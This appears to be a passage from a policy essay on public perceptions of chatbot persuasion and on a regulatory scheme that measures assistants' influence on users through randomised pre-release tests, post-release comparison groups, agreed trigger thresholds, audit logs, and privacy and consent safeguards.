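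Participants had seen that bots can be hard to spot, but they had learned nothing about whether bots change anyone's mind. People with larger increases in their rating of bots' influence on others tended to move towards supporting stricter rules, while changes in their rating of the influence on themselves made no difference. Changes in the gap between the two ratings didn't reliably predict support for stricter rules either. So worrying about others seems to matter more than feeling less vulnerable than them.

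These links were weak. All the measures together explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people's policy views moved. The study also had no control group, so some people may have answered differently just because they had seen the questions before. Because nobody measured the bots' actual influence, we can't tell whether the stricter preferences were excessive.

People support restrictions for reasons besides protecting others. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, surveyed 544 students and 727 other adults about pornography, heavy drinking and violence in the media. People who found the material offensive themselves were more likely to support censoring it. Perceived offence to others predicted support less well or not at all. Among the students, support for censoring pornography correlated at 0.55 with offence to themselves and 0.29 with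 perceived offence to others. Perceived *harm* to others, however, did predict support.

These surveys can't establish causation, since someone who already wants pornography banned may be more willing to call it offensive. They also weren't about AI. But if people's views on chatbots work similarly, a poll showing that most voters want to ban political chatbots would measure a mix of voters' fear for other people and their own distaste, not what the chatbots do.

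Unnecessary restrictions have drawbacks. A ban on persuasive chatbots would also cover one that helps people stop smoking, or one that raises support for a congestion charge by giving accurate traffic figures. People who make decisions out of fear for others can harm the people they mean to protect, as the officers in Davison's leaflet story may have done.

Still, public concern is not necessarily an illusion. When Douglas and Sutton measured actual attitude change, people were roughly right about others and underrated the effect on themselves. Voters who fear that chatbots will sway their neighbours may be right, but may not realise that chatbots can sway them too. To guard against both overestimating and underestimating AI's influence, a government should say what effect a restriction is meant to prevent, measure that effect, and let the restriction lapse if the effect turns out to be negligible.

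### Tests before and after release

A workable scheme starts with a randomised test before release. The company measures how its assistant and a neutral version each affect people's attitudes and a real choice they make, and commits to a limit on the difference before seeing the results. An outside body should choose the neutral version, so that the company can't pick one as persuasive as its own assistant.

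These tests can't reproduce months of use, or the rare conversation that goes badly wrong, so the company should keep a comparison group after release. Suppose an assistant with two million users is instructed to recommend a travel insurance policy. The company randomly gives 20,000 of them a version without that instruction. If 5.5% of the other users buy the policy and 5.0% of the comparison group do, the recommendation has raised sales by 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.8). That is about 10,000 extra customers, even though few of them may have noticed any pressure. The company can detect this small difference while changing the service for only 1% of users, because the rest serve as the other group.

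Each possible result should lead to an action that the company and the regulator have agreed in advance. With a limit of 1 point, the triggers might be:

| 95% confidence interval for the effect | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 point | Release the assistant | Keep the feature running |
| Includes 1 point | Run a larger test | Enlarge the comparison group and stop expanding the feature |
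| Entirely above 1 point | Hold back the feature | Switch the feature off while outsiders investigate |

The limit should depend on the stakes. A 1-point shift in people's choice of novel hardly matters, but the same shift could decide a close referendum or lead thousands of people to stop taking a medicine.

Crossing the limit shouldn't automatically lead to a penalty, because the persuasion may have been fair. People may have bought the insurance because the assistant correctly told them that their old policy didn't cover skiing. The investigators would read the conversations, check the claims in them and find out whether customers understood what they had bought. If the persuasion was honest, the regulator could allow it and record why.

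The company should also keep one fixed version as a long-term comparison. If it compared each update only with the one before, eight updates that each raised sales by 0.3 points would all pass, though together they would have raised sales by 2.4 points. Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. If the true effect were exactly at the limit, twelve independent monthly checks would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one interval entirely above it. The company can use wider intervals for frequent checks, or confirm an alarming result with new data unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

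### Outside access and its costs

Regulators and independent researchers need to be able to check these results. The logs should record which version each user received, the instructions behind it, what the assistant wrote and what the user then did. They should also include the options the assistant left out or placed last, because a transcript alone may not show them.

Such logs are intrusive. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics, and a conversation can identify someone even after the company removes her name. The AI Act leaves data protection law fully in force, as the guidelines confirm. For most checks, outsiders can run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only averages for large groups, without seeing any conversations. To investigate possible deception, they have to read transcripts, but they can start with a small random sample, remove identifying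 details and delete the sample afterwards.

A company could also use its safety records to make the assistant more persuasive, because the records show which arguments work on which people. The team that measures influence should therefore keep individual records away from the product and marketing teams, and delete them once it has checked the results.

Random comparisons also raise questions about consent. People may behave differently if the company describes an experiment in detail, but saying nothing means experimenting on them in secret. A reasonable compromise is to tell users when they sign up that the service compares versions, let them opt out, and have an independent board approve any comparison involving money, health or politics. The company has to record opt-outs before it assigns anyone to a version, so that the groups remain alike. If it believes a feature is seriously harming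 people, it should switch the feature off for everyone instead of waiting for a more precise estimate.

Small companies would struggle with the cost, so the duties should grow with the number of users and the stakes. A local bookshop's chatbot doesn't need a permanent comparison group. The scheme also only covers services whose operator controls the versions and keeps the logs. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer can write thousands of political messages with it, with no control group and no logs for anyone to inspect. Regulators could require tests before the developer releases such a model, but after that they would have to search for the campaigns on their own.
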